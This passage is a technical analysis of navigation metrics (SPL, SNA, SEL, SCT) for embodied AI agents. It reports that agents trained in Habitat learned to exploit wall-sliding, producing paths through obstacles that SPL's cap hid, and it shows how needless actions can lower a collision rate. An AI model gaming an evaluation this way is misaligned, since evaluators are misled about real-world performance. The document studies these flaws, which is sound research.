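In vision-and-language navigation, SPL can penalize an agent for following its instructions, because the described route may not be the shortest. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a winding route, where an agent that ignores the directions and goes straight to the goal has an SPL of 1.0, while one that follows them has an SPL of 0.17. The paper's alternative, Coverage weighted by Length Score, measures how closely the agent's path follows the described one, and gives the two agents 0.23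 and 0.87 respectively. The original Room-to-Room dataset avoids this problem because every described route is a shortest path. Jain and colleagues joined pairs of these paths end to end to create longer routes. In the new dataset's unseen buildings, the described routes average 20.2 m and the shortest paths 10.1 m, so an agent that followed every instruction perfectly would typically have an SPL of about 0.5.

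## Collisions and sliding along walls

A collision changes SPL only if it lengthens the agent's path or keeps the agent from reaching the goal, because the formula has no term for contact. The clumsy agent in the first example pushed against a wall four times and scored the same as an agent that touched nothing, since a blocked forward action adds nothing to the travelled length. It could have pushed 437 times within the limit of 500 actions and still received the same score.

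SPL gives a slightly lower score to a robot that keeps clear of obstacles than to one that brushes past them. A navigation mesh extends to the points where the robot's body touches the wall, so a shortest path on the mesh brushes every corner it goes around. In the earlier example of a goal behind a thin wall, the shortest path for a robot with a radius of 0.10 m is 8.35 m. If the robot stays 8 cm away from the door frame, it has to travel 8.59 m, and its path ratio falls to 0.97.

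### How sliding made collisions profitable

A real robot with bump sensors stops when it hits a wall. In early versions of Habitat, an agent that hit a wall at an angle slid along it instead. MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first Gibson simulator also did this by default, according to AI Habitat. Sliding is common in video game engines because it makes the controls feel smooth to a human player.

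In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents had learned to exploit sliding. When an agent touching an obstacle steps forward and collides, the simulator moves it along the obstacle's surface. The simulator then records the straight-line distance between the agent's positions before and after the step, even if that line passes through the obstacle, and SPL uses this distance.

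Suppose an agent faces north-east, touching a wall on its east side that ends 0.125 m further north, and takes a forward step of 0.25 m. The simulator slides it 0.125 m north to the end of the wall, and it then continues north-east for the remaining 0.125 m. The agent has moved 0.25 m, but the straight line between its start and end positions is 0.23 m long, and more than half of that line is inside the wall.

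This shortcut saves only 2 cm, so sliding probably helps agents more by keeping them moving. An agent that hits a wall at an angle of 30° still advances about 0.22 m along it. It needs more actions than an agent that walks parallel to the wall, but SPL doesn't count actions. Sliding will often bring the agent to the doorway even if it steers badly. Without sliding, the agent would stay where it hit the wall until it turned away.

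Kadian and colleagues describe some of the resulting paths as "better than optimal". SPL caps the path ratio at 1, so these paths get the same score as an optimal path, and the problem doesn't show up in the results.

### Nine agents in simulation and on a robot

Kadian and colleagues tested whether an agent that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot. They placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 m by 10 m laboratory room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout to make a copy for Habitat. Nine agents then steered a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, and a simulated robot of the same size. Each agent attempted five episodes per layout, three times over, for a total of 405 runs in reality and 405 in simulation. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total. An episode failed after 200 actions, and the team also set a limit of 40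 collisions to protect the robot.

All nine agents had trained in Habitat for 500 million steps. Some used a colour camera, some a depth camera, and some a program that estimates depth from colour images. Three had trained with sliding on and exact movement, and the other six with sliding off and noisy movement.

To measure how well simulation predicted reality, the team computed the correlation between the agents' scores in the two settings. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

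| | Sliding on, as in the 2019 challenge | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pairs of agents that SPL ranked in opposite orders | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The simulated robot moved exactly as commanded in both columns, so the improvement comes from turning sliding off. The team also tried different amounts of movement noise, but the correlation was highest with no noise. They suggest their noise model may not have matched the real robot.

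One of the reversals involved two agents that used estimated depth. In the simulated laboratory with sliding on, the agent trained with sliding scored 0.80 and the agent trained without it scored 0.75. On the robot, the agent trained with sliding scored 0.58 and the other scored 0.66.

Under the 2019 settings, SPL in simulation predicted performance on the robot much better than success rate did. Nearly all the agents succeeded in almost every simulated episode, so their success rates were too similar to predict the large differences between them on the robot. Their SPLs still differed because some took longer routes. With sliding off, the two measures predicted performance on the robot about equally well, so SPL's advantage may be limited to tests that are too easy.

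With only nine agents, the correlation estimates are imprecise. The standard 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.603, and from about 0.50 to 0.97 for 0.875. The comparison is probably more reliable than these overlapping intervals suggest, because both correlations use the same agents and real runs. However, the team chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine agents, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new agents.

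### What agents lost without sliding

Kadian and colleagues also tested the agents on the standard Gibson episodes, in scanned buildings with furniture. The last column of the table gives the SPL on the real robot in the laboratory.

| Sensor | Training | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | sliding, no noise | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth | sliding, no noise | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
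| Colour | sliding, no noise | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Depth | no sliding, half noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Depth | no sliding, full noise | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | no sliding, half noise | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | no sliding, full noise | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Colour | no sliding, half noise | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Colour | no sliding, full noise | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

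The depth agent trained with sliding lost almost half its SPL when the team turned sliding off. The three agents trained with sliding lost 0.27 on average, and the other six lost 0.17.

The six agents in the second figure trained without sliding, so they couldn't have learned to exploit it. They still did better with sliding on, presumably because it makes steering mistakes less harmful, and one of them had the highest score of all under the 2019 settings. Learning to exploit sliding therefore probably explains only part of the drop from 0.66 to 0.35. We can't tell from this experiment how large that part is, because the agents that trained with sliding also trained without movement noise, and no agent trained with both turned off.

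Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their laboratory results are milder. The three agents trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot, and the one with a colour camera was the best of the three colour agents. But the laboratory was a single room with box-shaped obstacles. Turning sliding off lowered the depth agent's score by 0.31 in the Gibson buildings, compared with 0.07 in the simulated laboratory, so the agents might have done much worse in a real furnished home.

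The team also tested how well an agent could do just by following walls. They wrote a program that walks straight towards the goal and, when it meets an obstacle, follows the wall in the shorter direction. The program had a full map and never got stuck. It scored an SPL of 0.46 on Gibson, compared with 0.59 for the best depth agent without sliding. On episodes longer than 10 m, the program scored 0.05 and the depth agent 0.23.

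### What the simulator got wrong and what SPL leaves out

The sliding and the straight-line measurement were faults of the simulator. SoftSPL would have had the same problem because it uses the same travelled length. Measuring the distance along the wall would have removed the shortcuts, but agents could still have steered carelessly and slid to the goal.

AI Habitat turned sliding off for the competition that began on 24 February 2020, soon after the first version of Kadian and colleagues' paper appeared in 2019. Batra and colleagues confirm that the change also applied to the ObjectGoal track. For the next competition, AI Habitat (2021) kept the same task specifications except for the tilt of the PointGoal camera. The winning PointGoal score fell sharply in 2020, but the organizers had also made the task harder in other ways, so the fall doesn't show how much sliding had helped.

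When sliding is turned off, a collision can waste an agent's actions and perhaps make it fail the episode, but SPL still doesn't penalise the contact itself. A robot that bumps into a glass cabinet, backs away and reaches the goal is penalised only for the extra distance it travelled. This part of the problem comes from the metric. Batra and colleagues describe sliding in detail, but their list of known issues with SPL doesn't mention collisions.

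The data for a better measure are easy to get. The evaluation program in AI Habitat's *habitat challenge* (2023) prints a collision count next to SPL. The competition judged agents by success and SPL, but the organizers reserved the right to use other metrics when differences in SPL were not statistically significant.

### Ways to count contact

Contact measures differ in what they score as equally bad. For example, three episodes might each last 50 actions. In the first, the agent brushes a door frame once and reaches the goal. In the second, it scrapes along a wall for 20 actions and reaches the goal by an equally long route. In the third, it touches nothing but stops halfway to the goal.

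| Measure | Brief touch | Long scrape | Clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Any collision in the episode | yes | yes | no |
| Actions in contact | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of actions in contact | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| Success without collision | no | no | no |

*TANGO* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot in cluttered spaces, reports SPL and the share of episodes with at least one collision. For its real-world trials, it also reports the mean number of collisions per trial, so repeated collisions count for more. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, divides the number of collisions by the number of time steps, and warns that this rate treats all collisions as equally severe. An agent can also lower the rate by taking needless actions. The clumsy agent had 4 collisions in 67 actions, a rate of 6.0%. The rate would have been 3.9% if the agent had made one more full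 turn on the spot.

Collision counts alone favour agents that hardly move, and two recent benchmarks avoid this by measuring collisions and success together. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the share of tasks the robot completes without a collision, so a robot that never reaches the goal gets no credit. It also counts the steps spent in contact, to distinguish a graze from a long scrape. *RT-Safe* (2026) reports SPL alongside a safe success rate, which requires the agent to arrive without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard. Its collision counts include failed episodes, where a lost agent may do the most damage.

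An evaluator could replace ordinary success in the SPL formula with collision-free success. This would give a single score that no agent could raise by hitting things, but the score would be even more all-or-nothing than SPL and very strict on long routes. An agent with an independent 1% chance of touching something at each action would complete 76% of 27-action episodes without contact, but only 13% of 200-action episodes.

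A limit on contact is less strict. Kadian and colleagues set theirs at 40 collisions, and an agent that exceeded it failed the episode and scored zero. AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (2022), a competition in which a robot moves objects around a home, limited force instead. An episode failed if the robot exerted more than 10 kN at any moment or accumulated more than 100 kN. Force is a better guide to damage than a collision count, but 10 kN is roughly the weight of a small car, so a robot could break most furniture without reaching the limit.

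### When contact is acceptable

In a cluttered home, a robot may have to push aside a shoe or a box to get through. Deitke and colleagues describe a competition, held in 2020 and 2021, whose organizers argued against always avoiding collisions. The Interactive Navigation Score therefore combines success with how much the robot disturbed the scene, and the best agents scored around 0.5. A simple collision count would penalize a robot as much for nudging a slipper out of the way as for knocking over a lamp.

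In the social version of the same competition, the robot moved among simulated pedestrians. The episode ended if it came within 0.3 m of a person. It lost points for coming within 0.5 m, though it sometimes had to do so to reach its goal. The Social Navigation Score is the average of personal-space compliance and a time-based variant of SPL, and the best agents reached about 0.45. Some agents failed because they were too cautious to get past obstacles in time, and others because they ran into people.

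Averaging the two parts can also reward an agent for doing nothing. If an agent that stands still in an empty corner gets full marks for personal space, it scores 0.5 without reaching any goals, which is more than the best agents scored. Multiplying the two parts would give that agent a score of 0.

### Whether SPL can stand in for safety

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* acknowledges that SPL was not designed as a safety metric but suggests that it still carries some information about safety, because detours often indicate navigation failures that affect safety. This is plausible for an agent that wanders lost. That reasoning fails for agents that slide along walls, because their collisions shortened their paths, and for a careful robot that takes a slightly longer route to keep its distance.

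The household benchmark, by contrast, leaves path length out of its safety index, on the grounds that length mostly reflects the choice of route and not caution near obstacles. It reports path length separately, relative to a route planned with the obstacle moved out of the way. A robot that goes around the obstacle will therefore often look less efficient than the reference, so readers need the collision figures to tell whether the detour was worthwhile.

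SPL and safety can improve together. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) reports that its driving system raised the success rate by 4% and SPL by 11%, while reducing collisions, counted together with traffic violations, to 1.2% of episodes, less than half the rate of an earlier system. The paper attributes the drop in collisions mainly to detailed map data that ruled out unsafe manoeuvres, so the shorter routes may not be why the driving was safer.

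Collision figures would be most useful in tests on physical robots, but some of these tests report fewer measures than simulated ones. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025), a study of drones, uses SPL as its primary metric in simulation and reports the collision rate separately. For real flights, it reports only the success rate. Wang and colleagues tested agents that follow written directions on a robot in ten real scenes. An agent with only a colour camera succeeded in 61% of episodes in simulation and 22% on the robot, while a system with separate planning and control succeeded in 51% on the robot. They conclude that current methods are not robust enough at avoiding obstacles, yet none of the nine standard metrics in their survey counts collisions.

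## Turning, pausing and computing time

The travelled length in SPL is the sum of the distances between an agent's successive positions. Turning on the spot or standing still adds nothing to this sum, so neither lowers the agent's path ratio.

### A free look-around

An agent that turns in 10° steps needs 36 actions to look all the way around a room before it sets off. The simulated robots that Yokoyama and colleagues tested turned at up to 10° per second and drove at up to 0.25 m/s. At those speeds, a full turn takes 36 seconds, in which the robot could have driven 9 m. The turn doesn't affect SPL, although a 9 m detour on a 9 m route would halve it.

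An agent designed purely for SPL should therefore look around often, because the extra views may keep it from taking a wrong route, which does lower the score. Batra and colleagues note that an agent could always build a panorama this way before moving.

Only the limit on the number of actions restricts how much the agent can look around. If it makes a full turn before every forward move, each 0.25 m takes 37 actions, and the usual 500 actions are enough for 13 moves, or 3.25 m. The goal 5 m north and 3 m west takes 23 moves, so the agent would run out of actions before reaching it. But it could make a full turn before 13 of those moves and still finish, after 495 actions. With the 30° turns of the ObjectGoal competition, a full turn takes only 12 actions, so the agent could make one before every move on a straight route of up to 9.5 m.

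Some benchmarks limit actions more strictly. Garg and colleagues allow three times as many actions as the reference route needs. On a 27-action route, that would leave enough spare actions for one full turn in 10° steps, but not two. They also allow only eight actions in one place, so an agent could not complete even one full turn.

### Whether a turn should cost anything

Batra and colleagues defend SPL on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the robot's action set, and that defence applies here too. SPL also treats a robot with a panoramic camera the same as one that has to turn to get the same view. In Wang and colleagues' real-world tests, a system with a single forward-facing camera tended to begin with a full turn on the spot, while a system with a panoramic camera did not. If the two then took the same route, they would get the same SPL, but the first robot's user would wait longer.

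The time a look-around adds depends on how fast the robot turns. At 60° per second, a full 360° look-around takes 6 seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.25 m/s would cover 1.5 m. A single quick turn at the start hardly matters, but a slow turn before every decision could take up most of the episode.

Turning also uses energy, and the robot's computer and sensors draw power even while it stands still. Batra and colleagues suggest measuring energy use as one alternative, and cite *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)* (2019). That benchmark's Effort Efficiency score is based on the mass the robot displaces and the force it applies in interactions. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (2021) describes the score as a penalty for moving and pushing objects. A robot that turns on the spot on an empty floor would probably lose nothing under this score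 either.

The defence is a good reason to leave turning out of a measure of path length, but a weaker reason to use path length to measure overall efficiency, especially when an evaluator can record time as easily as distance.

### Success weighted by Number of Actions

Chen, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation*, proposed a score that counts actions instead of metres. Their agents had to find the source of a sound, such as a phone ringing in another room, without knowing where it was. Success weighted by Number of Actions (SNA) is

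$$\text{SNA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i^a}{\max(\ell_i^a,\,p_i^a)}$$

where $\ell_i^a$ is the number of actions it takes to follow the shortest path and $p_i^a$ is the number of actions the agent executed. The table applies it to the goal 5 m north and 3 m west, which a direct agent reaches in 27 actions.

| Agent | Actions | Time at one action per second | SPL | SNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
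| Goes straight to the goal | 27 | 27 s | 1 | 1 |
| Looks around once, then goes | 63 | 63 s | 1 | 0.43 |
| Looks around before 13 of its moves | 495 | 495 s | 1 | 0.05 |

The penalty is larger on short routes, as it is for detours under SPL. One look-around lowers the score to 0.43 when the reference is 27 actions, but only to 0.85 when it is 200.

Chen and colleagues' results show that agents with the same SPL can differ widely in SNA. They compared their agent with an earlier one in Replica, a set of scanned apartments, offices and other interiors, using sounds that neither had heard in training. In their results table, both agents had an SPL of 34.7%, but the new one had an SNA of 27.1% and the earlier one 16.7%. (In the paper's text, the new agent's SPL is 2.8% lower, which doesn't match the table.) Dividing each score by the agent's success rate gives similar mean path ratios, 0.66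 for the new agent and 0.68 for the earlier one, but very different action ratios, 0.51 and 0.33. The earlier agent chose one action at a time and sometimes moved back and forth around an obstacle. The new one picked a point some distance away and used a planner to get there.

SPL and SNA can also rank agents differently. In Matterport3D, again with unfamiliar sounds, a version of the new agent without these intermediate points scored 25.5% on SPL and 11.0% on SNA. A version without maps scored lower on SPL (20.5%) but higher on SNA (15.5%).

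Chen and colleagues' training reward included 10 points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.01 points for each action. Looking around for 36 actions would subtract only 0.36 points, so an agent trained this way has only a small incentive to avoid needless turns.

### Where counting actions goes wrong

SNA lacks the comparability across robots that Batra and colleagues valued. Suppose a second robot turns in 30° steps. It needs one turn instead of three to face the goal, so its reference is 25 actions, and a look-around takes 12. After one look-around it scores 25/37, or 0.68, while the robot with 10° steps scores 0.43. Both robots drove the same path and turned through the same angle, and if they turn at the same speed, they took the same time. Dividing by the reference count would correct for step size only if the robots' turning and forward steps differed in size by the same factor.

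SNA also counts a 10° turn and a 0.25 m move as one action each. This is fair at Yokoyama and colleagues' speeds, where each takes one second. If the robot instead turned at 60° per second, the look-around would take as long as six forward moves, but SNA would still count it as 36 actions.

Yokoyama and colleagues also object that the reference count comes from the shortest path, which may not take the fewest actions. A shortest path that weaves between tables might take 20 forward moves, 18 turns and a stop, for a total of 39 actions. A route around the tables might take 24 forward moves, 6 turns and a stop, for a total of 31. An agent that goes around the tables could waste eight actions and still score 1. *ADAPT* describes a perfect SNA as reaching the target in the minimum possible number of actions, which is a different reference in such cases. Success weighted by Completion Time (SCT)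 avoids the problem by using the fastest path for the robot in question.

Finally, researchers have to decide which actions to count. *Omnidirectional Information Gathering for Knowledge Transfer-based Audio-Visual Navigation* (2023) reports SNA but excludes the actions its agent takes to collect information, as irrelevant to decision-making. If those actions include turning to look or listen, the score omits the turning it was meant to penalize. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, count every rotation in their object-search tests, so a full turn adds 12 steps to their reported step count.

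SNA is still used, mostly in audio-visual navigation. *ADAPT* reports it alongside SPL because an agent may rotate repeatedly or try to drive into obstacles without lengthening its path. *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) also reports both scores. In its task, the goal makes a sound for only part of the episode, so an agent that wastes actions early has to do more of the search in silence. *Dynamical Audio-Visual Navigation* (2022) adapts SNA to moving sound sources by comparing the agent's action count with the number of actions needed to reach the earliest point where it could intercept the source.

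### Success weighted by Episode Length

*Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023) introduces a very similar score for ObjectGoal navigation, Success weighted by Episode Length (SEL). A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{w_i}{\max(e_i,\,w_i)}$$

where $e_i$ is the length of the agent's episode and $w_i$ is the shortest possible length of an episode that reaches the target object. SEL is the mean score over all episodes. If length means the number of steps, the formula differs from SNA only in its reference. The paper obtains $w_i$ by running an expert agent that has access to the simulator's hidden information. If the expert takes more steps than necessary, the reference is too long, and other agents can waste steps without lowering their scores.

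The paper added SEL after its agent scored lower than the baseline on SPL despite finding objects in far fewer steps. The agent scored much higher than the baseline on SEL. Choosing a new metric after seeing the results calls for some caution, but the explanation is plausible, since an agent can save many steps by turning less without shortening its path. The paper also reports curvature, which is higher when an agent turns and changes direction more often.

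*RoboTron-Nav* (2025) uses the same formula but describes it as comparing the shortest possible path with the agent's actual path, which would describe SPL equally well. Readers need to know whether "length" means metres, steps or seconds, because only steps and seconds include turning.

An evaluator could also report the average time of the successful episodes. Yokoyama and colleagues rejected this because the average doesn't show how fast the robot could have been, and it rises when the buildings are larger.

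### Time spent computing

Turning at least uses up actions. Computing doesn't, because a simulator normally waits for the agent's next action, however long that takes. SPL, SNA and SEL therefore all ignore it. On a physical robot that stands still while a model computes, the total time is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{move}} + K\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{network}})$$

where $T_{\text{move}}$ is the time spent driving and turning, $K$ is the number of times the robot queries the model, and the other two terms are the computing time and network delay for each query.

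With large vision-language models, an agent can easily spend more time waiting for the model than moving. Suppose the direct agent needs 27 seconds to carry out its 27 actions, and queries a model that takes 7 seconds to answer before each one. It stands still for 189 seconds and finishes after 216. If the model returned nine actions at a time, the agent would wait 21 seconds and finish after 48. Its SPL and SNA would be 1 in both cases.

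Seven seconds of computation per step is realistic. *Fast-SmartWay* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the time per step for a real robot that follows written directions. The earlier SmartWay system turns the robot through a full circle to take 12 pictures, and each step took 29.25 seconds, including 6.85 for the model's computation. The new system usually takes three pictures facing forward, and each step took 12.39 seconds, with 5.13 for perception and 7.26 for computation. Computation took slightly longer, so the whole saving came from the rest of the step, presumably because the robot turned less. Over ten steps, the difference is almost three minutes.

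The time per query can be misleading by itself. In Wang and colleagues' real-world tests, the system with the panoramic camera called a 72-billion-parameter model through a remote service and took longer to compute each decision than the other system. But it needed so many fewer decisions that its total computing time was lower. These measurements understate how long a user would wait because they leave out the robot's movement and network delays, which Wang and colleagues observed could slow the robot substantially.

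*PanoVLN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports path efficiency and navigation time, but in separate tests. In simulation, the system had a success rate of 77.3% and an SPL of 70.6% on R2R-CE. On a four-legged robot, it took less time than four earlier systems and made fewer queries and pauses. The robot stopped to wait for every response, and the network added an average of 272 milliseconds per query, not counting the model's own computation. PanoVLN predicts 18 actions at a time and carries out more or fewer of them depending on how certain the predictions are. On a route of 100 actions, querying every 18 actions instead of before every action would reduce the network delay from 27 seconds to less than 2.

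If a navigation score included computing time, it would depend on the processor and the network, so the same agent taking the same route would score higher on faster hardware. Within one study, researchers can control for this by running every system on the same equipment, as the PanoVLN tests did with one type of robot, camera and graphics card. For comparisons between studies, it is more useful to report the number of queries and the time per query separately, along with the hardware. Readers can then estimate how long the robot would take with a faster model or a better connection.

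## Success weighted by Completion Time

Success weighted by Completion Time (SCT) has the same form as SPL but compares times instead of lengths. Yokoyama and colleagues score each episode by the ratio of the fastest possible time to the agent's time, so the score for a whole test is

$$\text{SCT} = \frac{S_1 q_1 + S_2 q_2 + \dots + S_N q_N}{N}, \qquad q_i = \frac{T_i}{\max(T_i,\,C_i)}$$

As before, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $C_i$ is the time the agent took, and $T_i$ is the shortest time a robot with the same speed limits could have taken to reach the goal. If a robot always drove at top speed and never had to turn, its SCT would equal its SPL, because its times would be proportional to its distances. Real robots take time to turn, and many also pause. SCT counts this time in seconds, so unlike Success weighted by Number of Actions, it doesn't depend on the size of the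 robot's actions.

### Why the shortest path may not be the fastest

How long a route takes depends on the robot's speed limits, the direction it faces at the start, and whether it can turn while moving. A point-turn agent must stop to turn, but a unicycle agent can also drive in curves, as can common indoor robots such as the LoCoBot and the TurtleBot.

Suppose a robot can drive at up to 0.25 m/s and turn at up to 10° per second. The goal is 4 m away across an empty floor, 60° to the left of the robot's heading. A point-turn agent turns for 6 seconds and then drives straight for 16 seconds. A unicycle agent can start driving immediately, while it turns. At full speed and its full turning rate, it follows a circle with a radius of 1.43 m. After turning about 76°, it faces the goal and drives the last 2.5 m straight. It has to turn more than 60° because the goal's direction shifts further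 left as the robot moves forward.

| | Turn first | Curve, then drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled length | 4.00 m | 4.36 m |
| Time | 22.0 s | 17.4 s |
| SPL | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| SCT | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The agent that curves arrives 4.6 seconds earlier but has the lower SPL. The gap is smaller for a robot that turns faster. At 30° per second, the agent that turns first takes 18.0 seconds and has an SCT of 0.91, while the agent that curves takes 16.4 seconds.

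Sometimes a unicycle agent should also turn on the spot. If the goal is 4 m directly behind it, driving off immediately would take it away from the goal. If it turns at 10° per second, its fastest option is to turn about 111° before it starts to move, which gets it there in 29 seconds. An agent that turns the full 180° before moving takes 34 seconds.

### How RRT*-Unicycle estimates the fastest time

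A navigation mesh is enough to find the shortest path, but it contains no information about how fast a robot turns or which way it faces. Yokoyama and colleagues therefore adapted RRT*, the planner they used for shortest paths in the real apartment. In their version, RRT*-Unicycle, every point in the tree has a heading as well as a position, and the planner minimizes time instead of length. It repeats three steps:

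1. **Sampling.** The planner picks a random point on the free floor. It takes about 80% of its points from the area around the best route found so far or, until it has one, around the shortest path. If a point is too far from the tree, the planner moves it closer, and discards it if it lands in an obstacle.
2. **Choosing a parent.** For each nearby point already in the tree, the planner calculates how soon the robot could reach the new point by going through it. It connects the new point to the one that gives the earliest arrival without a collision. The robot's heading on arrival becomes the new point's heading.
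3. **Rewiring.** As in the ordinary version, the planner reroutes neighbouring points through the new one wherever that gets the robot there sooner.

At the end, the planner calculates the total time to the goal through each point close to it and picks the lowest.

To connect two points, the planner assumes that the robot turns on the spot if this saves time, then drives a single circular arc at top speed. A lookup table lists how far the robot should turn first. This approximation can overestimate the fastest time. In the example above, the best single connection is a 9° turn followed by one long arc, which takes 19.2 seconds, while the true fastest time is 17.4 seconds. Using 19.2 seconds as the reference would raise the SCT of the agent that turns first from 0.79 to 0.87. The planner can get closer to the true time by adding intermediate points, since it can then join a tight arc to a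 nearly straight one.

Rewiring introduces another error because both points already have fixed headings, so the planner adds a turn on the spot at the end to make the robot face the right way. Yokoyama and colleagues acknowledge that this extra turn leads to an overestimate of the time. They found that the planner still came close to the optimum with enough points, but they give no figure for the remaining error.

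With too little planning time, the error can be large. *MeshSIPP* (2026) compares planners among moving obstacles and reports median cost ratios of up to 3.9 for variants of RRT* with a fixed time budget. The errors in SCT references are probably far smaller, because planning in an empty apartment is much easier than planning around moving obstacles.

All of these approximations make the reference time too long, which raises SCT, and the cap at 1 can hide the error, as it does for SPL. The reference time also covers the full path to the goal, while the agent may stop 0.2 m away and save up to 0.8 seconds. The reference time could also be too short, because the planner checks for collisions only at regularly spaced points along each arc and might miss a thin obstacle.

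### Three sets of actions in simulation

Yokoyama and colleagues trained PointGoal agents with three sets of actions, using the speed limits from the first example. The point-turn agent could drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Unicycle-6 could also drive at full speed while turning left or right. Unicycle-15 added half speeds for driving and turning. Each agent chose one action per second, using a depth camera and a sensor for its own position.

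They trained each agent twice, once with a shaped reward and once with a decaying reward, then tested all six on 497 episodes in seven Gibson buildings. The last two columns cover only the 87% of episodes that all six agents solved, which removes the effect of different success rates. All values are percentages.

| Agent | Reward | Success rate | SPL | SCT | SPL, shared episodes | SCT, shared episodes |
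|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-turn | shaped | 94.2 | 88.4 | 65.8 | 95.1 | 71.3 |
| Point-turn | decaying | 94.0 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 94.9 | 71.8 |
| Unicycle-6 | shaped | 93.2 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| Unicycle-6 | decaying | 98.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Unicycle-15 | shaped | 94.4 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 88.4 |
| Unicycle-15 | decaying | 95.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 91.1 |

On the shared episodes, the point-turn agents took shorter routes but needed much more time. An SCT of 72% corresponds to taking about 39% longer than the reference, and an SCT of 94% to about 7% longer. The point-turn agents rank first on SPL by three to five points but last on SCT by 17 to 22.

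The disagreement is less clear over all 497 episodes. The better Unicycle-6 agent had about the same SPL as the point-turn agents because its higher success rate made up for its longer routes.

Unicycle-15 could do everything Unicycle-6 could, yet it was no faster. The first example suggests a reason, since its fastest path uses only full speed with either full turning or none, and Unicycle-6 already has those actions. Unicycle-15's half speeds may help near obstacles, but they also give the agent more to learn.

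The way the agents were selected slightly favours SCT in this comparison. During training, Yokoyama and colleagues evaluated versions of each agent on 497 other episodes, in different buildings, and kept the version with the highest SCT. If they had selected for SPL, the unicycle agents might have taken shorter routes. The selection method is unlikely to explain the large gap in SCT, since they selected the point-turn agents the same way.

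### When the score becomes part of the reward

These agents learn by trial and error from a reward, a number they receive after each action. If the reward includes SPL, training will push them towards short routes even when longer ones are faster. Yokoyama and colleagues describe an earlier point-turn agent by Wijmans and colleagues that achieved over 96% success and an SPL above 0.91. When that agent reached the goal, it received a final reward proportional to its SPL in that episode.

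Suppose success earns 2.5 points and each action loses 0.01, as in Yokoyama and colleagues' experiments. In the first example, the agent that turns first needs 22 actions, and the one that curves needs about 18.

| Reward for reaching the goal | Turn first | Curve, then drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| 2.5 points times SPL | 2.28 | 2.12 |

Multiplying the reward by SPL gives the slower route a higher reward. Training algorithms usually give later rewards slightly less weight, which favours the faster route and could cancel this effect. The experiment can't show how strong the effect is in practice, because Yokoyama and colleagues left SPL out of both reward schemes.

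They tested a different link to the shortest path. Under the shaped reward, the agent also earned one point for every metre by which an action reduced its geodesic distance to the goal. If $D_t$ is that distance after action $t$, the reward for each action was

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t) - 0.01$$

with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Under the decaying reward, $\beta$ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. From then on, an agent could earn more only by succeeding more often or arriving sooner. The distance term was still necessary at the start. Without it, an agent that hardly ever reached the goal would have done best to stop immediately and avoid the cost of further actions.

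The decaying reward made almost no difference to the point-turn agent, but it raised SCT by 6.8 points for Unicycle-6 and 4.6 points for Unicycle-15. About three-quarters of the gain came from succeeding more often for Unicycle-6 and from being faster for Unicycle-15.

Yokoyama and colleagues explain these gains by saying that the distance term encouraged agents to follow the shortest path. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance terms for an episode add up to the initial distance minus the final one, whatever route the agent takes. In the first example, both agents would collect 4 points. The distance term may instead have made the incentive to hurry negligible by comparison, since arriving four actions sooner is worth only 0.04 points.

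Chance may also have played a part. The published confidence intervals for the success rates are only as wide as 497 episodes would produce, so they don't appear to account for differences between training runs. A second run with the same reward might have produced a noticeably better or worse agent.

### Two routes in a real apartment

Yokoyama and colleagues also tested a point-turn agent and a Unicycle-6 agent on a LoCoBot. They retrained both with a turning speed of 30° per second, because the real robot often barely moved when told to turn at 10° per second. They also turned off sliding in the simulator. Each agent drove two routes three times, and the table shows the averages.

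| | Point-turn | Unicycle-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 73.5 s | 47.8 s |
| Travelled length | 6.81 m | 6.95 m |
| SPL | 91% | 89% |
| SCT | 37% | 57% |

The unicycle agent needed 35% less time, although its paths were slightly longer. It averaged 42 seconds on one route and 54 on the other, compared with 61 and 86 for the other agent. These gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, so the unicycle agent is fairly clearly faster, but six runs per agent in one apartment are too few to measure its advantage precisely. The two-point difference in SPL could easily be chance.

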